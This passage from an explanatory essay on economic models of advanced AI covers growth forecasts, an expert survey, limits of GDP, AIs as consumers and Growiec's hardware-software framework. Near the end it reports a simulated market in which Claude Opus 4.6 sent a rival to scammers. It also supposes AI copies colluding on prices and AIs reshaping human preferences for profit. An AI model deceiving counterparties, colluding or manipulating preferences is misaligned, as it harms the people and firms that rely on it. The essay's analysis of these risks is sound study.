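| 200 million, after one year | 169 | 77 | 30% |
| 800 million, after three years | 322 | 56 | 12% |
| 3.2 billion, after five years | 741 | 37 | 3% |

"Labour" receives two thirds of income in every row because the formula fixes its share. By the last row, nearly all of that money goes to whoever owns the AI, so the constant share does not mean that workers do well.

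If capital grew as fast as labour, wages would return to their old level and output would grow twentyfold, but people's pay would still be only 3 per cent of income. At first, though, capital could not grow that fast. Suppose a country's capital is worth three years of output, a quarter of output is invested and 5 per cent of capital wears out each year. If labour doubled every year, output would grow by about 60 per cent in the first year and 75 per cent in the fifth. Cunningham's prediction that output would soon be roughly doubling every year is therefore about right for this model, though reaching that rate would take most of a decade.

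Land and energy would eventually stop this growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) finds that the physical limits on both are at least some orders of magnitude above current use. But if energy use doubled every year along with the economy, a thousandfold margin would be gone in ten years.

Cunningham also considers the objection that new technology spreads slowly. He supposes that actual output closes 3.5 per cent of the gap to potential output each year, a rate that would halve a fixed gap in 20 years. If potential output grew by 59 per cent a year, actual output would rise by 2 per cent in the first year and 23 per cent in the fifth. A slow start would therefore be little evidence against a boom. But the calculation assumes that firms change proportionally faster as the gap widens. If they could reorganise only a limited number of offices and factories a year, the delay would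 last much longer.

Another common objection is that some kinds of work will hold back the rest. Cunningham replies that if people are still a bottleneck, AGI has not arrived, because AGI can by definition do everything they can. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows how much this reply depends on that definition. If compute is limited, human physical work can survive because automating it would take too much compute. If compute grows without limit, human physical work survives only if there is at least one essential physical task that no amount of compute can do.

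### Why experts forecast much slower growth

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) about the future of the US economy. In the survey's rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Economists gave this a 14 per cent chance. The table shows the median forecasts of annual growth for 2045 to 2049.

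| | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid | 80 per cent range if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0 to 7.0% |
| 52 AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3 to 9.3% |
| 38 superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0 to 7.0% |
| 401 members of the public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5 to 7.1% |

In the rapid scenario, economists also expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62 per cent to 55 per cent by 2050, with AI responsible for about 10 million lost jobs. They expect the richest tenth of households to own 80 per cent of wealth, up from 71 per cent in 2023.

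Cunningham finds these growth forecasts hard to understand, because the rapid scenario is close to his definition of AGI and leaves another 20 years for AI to improve. He had argued in 2025 that people disagree mainly about whether such AI will arrive. Karger and colleagues found instead that experts' long-run forecasts differ mostly because experts disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy.

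Economists pointed to the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, to an ageing population, and to the time needed to build power plants and data centres. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reports that several doubted a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has. That history is weak evidence about AGI, because no country has ever doubled its workforce in a year, as AGI might in effect allow.

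A simple calculation shows how slow adoption would have to be to match economists' forecasts. Suppose AI takes over a fraction *f* of all work at no cost, people move to the rest, and every kind of work has to expand in step. This multiplies output by 1/(1 − *f*). The forecasts imply that rapid AI progress would make the economy 25 per cent larger in 2050 than economists otherwise expect. In this calculation, that gain means AI would have taken over only an extra fifth of all work, two decades after it surpassed people at most of it. If it took over 90 per cent, output would rise tenfold, or about 12 per cent a year for 20 years. Bottlenecks explain why growth might fall far short of Cunningham's, but growth of 3.5 per cent also requires very slow adoption, or setbacks such as war and unrest.

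The survey is better evidence of what economists think than of what will happen, and even its evidence on opinion is limited. Only about 3 per cent of the experts invited completed it, and two of the 69 economists came from the group of well-known economists. Karger and colleagues adjusted the economists' results for experience and location.

The choice of category can make a large difference even within one model. A simulation by the research organisation RAND compared AI as specialised tools with AI as agents that can replicate themselves. The economy grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster with agents, which made it about twice as large after 20 years as the economy with tools.

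### What GDP can miss

Byrnes's third complaint is that the world could change beyond recognition without much growth in GDP. Real GDP growth is roughly the average growth in the output of different products, weighted by spending on each. When AI makes a product almost free, total spending on it may shrink, so growth in its output counts for less.

In a passage quoted in *On Not Feeling the AGI*, the growth economist Dietrich Vollrath argues that explosive growth may "eat itself" as the fastest-improving products get cheaper and make up less of people's spending. In his example, productivity rises by 50 per cent for one product and 10 per cent for another. If output rises at the same rates and people spend equally on both, the economy grows by 30 per cent. If the first product gets so cheap that it makes up only a tenth of spending, growth falls to 14 per cent, even though productivity is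 still rising just as fast for each product. Trammell goes further in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, saying that real GDP "is not a quantity" at all.

AEI's *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction* makes a related argument from the Baumol effect. Employers whose workers do not become more productive still have to match the pay offered by employers whose workers do, so their products take up a growing share of spending. AEI adds that even doubling productivity would be groundbreaking.

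Low GDP forecasts are therefore compatible with enormous change in what people can buy and do. But the survey results still partly conflict with Byrnes's view, because most of the economists surveyed also expected more than half of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, and that forecast does not depend on how statisticians weight prices.

### When the consumer is an AI

In February 2026, Kulveit extended the criticism to categories that economists rarely question. An AI that owned property and had goals would be a consumer, because it would spend money on things it wanted for their own sake. This counters the claim that AI companies will always need human customers. Byrnes gives the example of Jeff Bezos, who spends about $2 billion a year on rockets. If AIs spent their money on similarly ambitious projects, the economy could keep growing with hardly any human customers.

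An economy with advanced AI could grow while people consume less. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods and people buy all of them. Later it produces 1,000 units, of which AIs buy 950. GDP has risen tenfold, but people's consumption has halved. This could happen even if every trade were voluntary.

Economists usually take people's preferences as given. Kulveit compares a person dealing with far more capable AIs to a five-year-old, whose parents can often change what the child wants just by explaining the consequences or offering something new. He suggests that people may need legal protection like children's. The possibility that AIs could change preferences is a serious problem for Imas's forecast that people will keep paying for human teachers, nurses and artists, since a company selling AI nurses would profit from weakening the preference for human ones.

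Models of competition also depend on the number of competitors, which is hard to define when AIs can copy themselves, merge, or run as thousands of instances of one system. In the market that Fish and colleagues studied, a single owner would charge more than two competing firms. If both firms used copies of one AI that cared only about their combined profit, they would charge the higher price even though they were legally separate sellers. Similarly, three AIs might each protect people from the other two if they were rivals, but not if they were copies with the same goal.

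Kulveit also thinks AI could change which work companies do themselves. Ronald Coase explained that a company does work itself when managing employees costs less than finding, contracting with and checking outsiders. Suppose a job costs $100 in wages and $20 in management inside the company, or $95 plus $35 in contracting costs outside. Doing it in-house costs $120, which is $10 less than hiring an outsider. If AI cut both kinds of overhead by 90 per cent, the job would cost $102 inside and $98.50 outside, so the company would hire the outsider. If AI cut only management costs, the company would have even more reason to keep the job in-house.

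AI could also make outsiders harder to trust. In one of Andon Labs' simulated markets, a rival asked Claude Opus 4.6 to recommend good suppliers, and Claude gave the rival contact details for scammers.

Kulveit illustrates why hidden assumptions matter with a forecast that relies on ten of them. If each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 0.6 per cent. This calculation is correct only if the assumptions are independent. If they tend to be right or wrong together, the chance is higher, up to 60 per cent.

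A fair objection to Kulveit is that he rarely shows which economic results fail. AIs that consume undermine the inference from economic growth to human welfare, which most reassuring arguments based on the models rely on. They do not undermine predictions of very fast growth or a falling labour share, and may make both more likely.

### Repairing the categories

Some replies to Byrnes blame particular economists rather than economics. The field already has concepts that cut across labour and capital, such as human capital, the skills people acquire by investing in education. Tyler Cowen, whom Byrnes criticises by name, has written that AI is partly more labour, partly more capital and partly better technology. *What Will Remain for People to Do* quotes a group of eminent researchers who wrote in 2017 that history books are "usually a safer guide to the future" than science fiction, but finds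 that this scepticism has weakened as more economists model AGI.

Jakub Growiec, an economist in Warsaw, largely agrees with the critics and proposes different categories. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, start from the idea that producing anything takes physical action and the information to direct it. They write output as

*Y* = *F*(*X*, *S*)

where *X* is hardware and *S* is software. Hardware includes machines, computer chips and human muscle. Software includes digital programs and human thought. Hardware and software need each other, but within each category people and machines can replace one another. *The Hardware-Software Model*, an earlier version, treats the usual model of capital and labour as a special case.

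This division separates the physical part of a job from the part that requires judgement, since AI can affect each separately. In nursing, for example, robots compete with people for the physical work, and AI competes with them for the work that requires judgement. The division also separates an AI's program, which is easy to copy, from the chips that run it, which are not. Smith's hope that scarce compute will protect wages therefore depends on hardware staying scarce.

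The framework also shows why the last step of automation matters. Suppose each unit of output takes an hour of machine time and an hour of thinking, and people can supply 100 hours of thinking. If digital software can do 90 per cent of the thinking, output can reach 1,000 units, after which more machines add nothing. If digital software can do all the thinking, output grows with the number of machines. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that in one of Growiec's models, fully automating either production or research is enough to set off runaway growth.

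Bottlenecks therefore keep the older models useful until AI can do everything, and Growiec's categories remain usable afterwards. But his categories describe how an economy produces things, not who owns those things or whether AI has wants of its own. In *The Hardware-Software Framework*, a 2025 post introducing the work, Growiec writes that future growth will most likely stop benefiting humanity, and that he is therefore turning to the study of existential risk.
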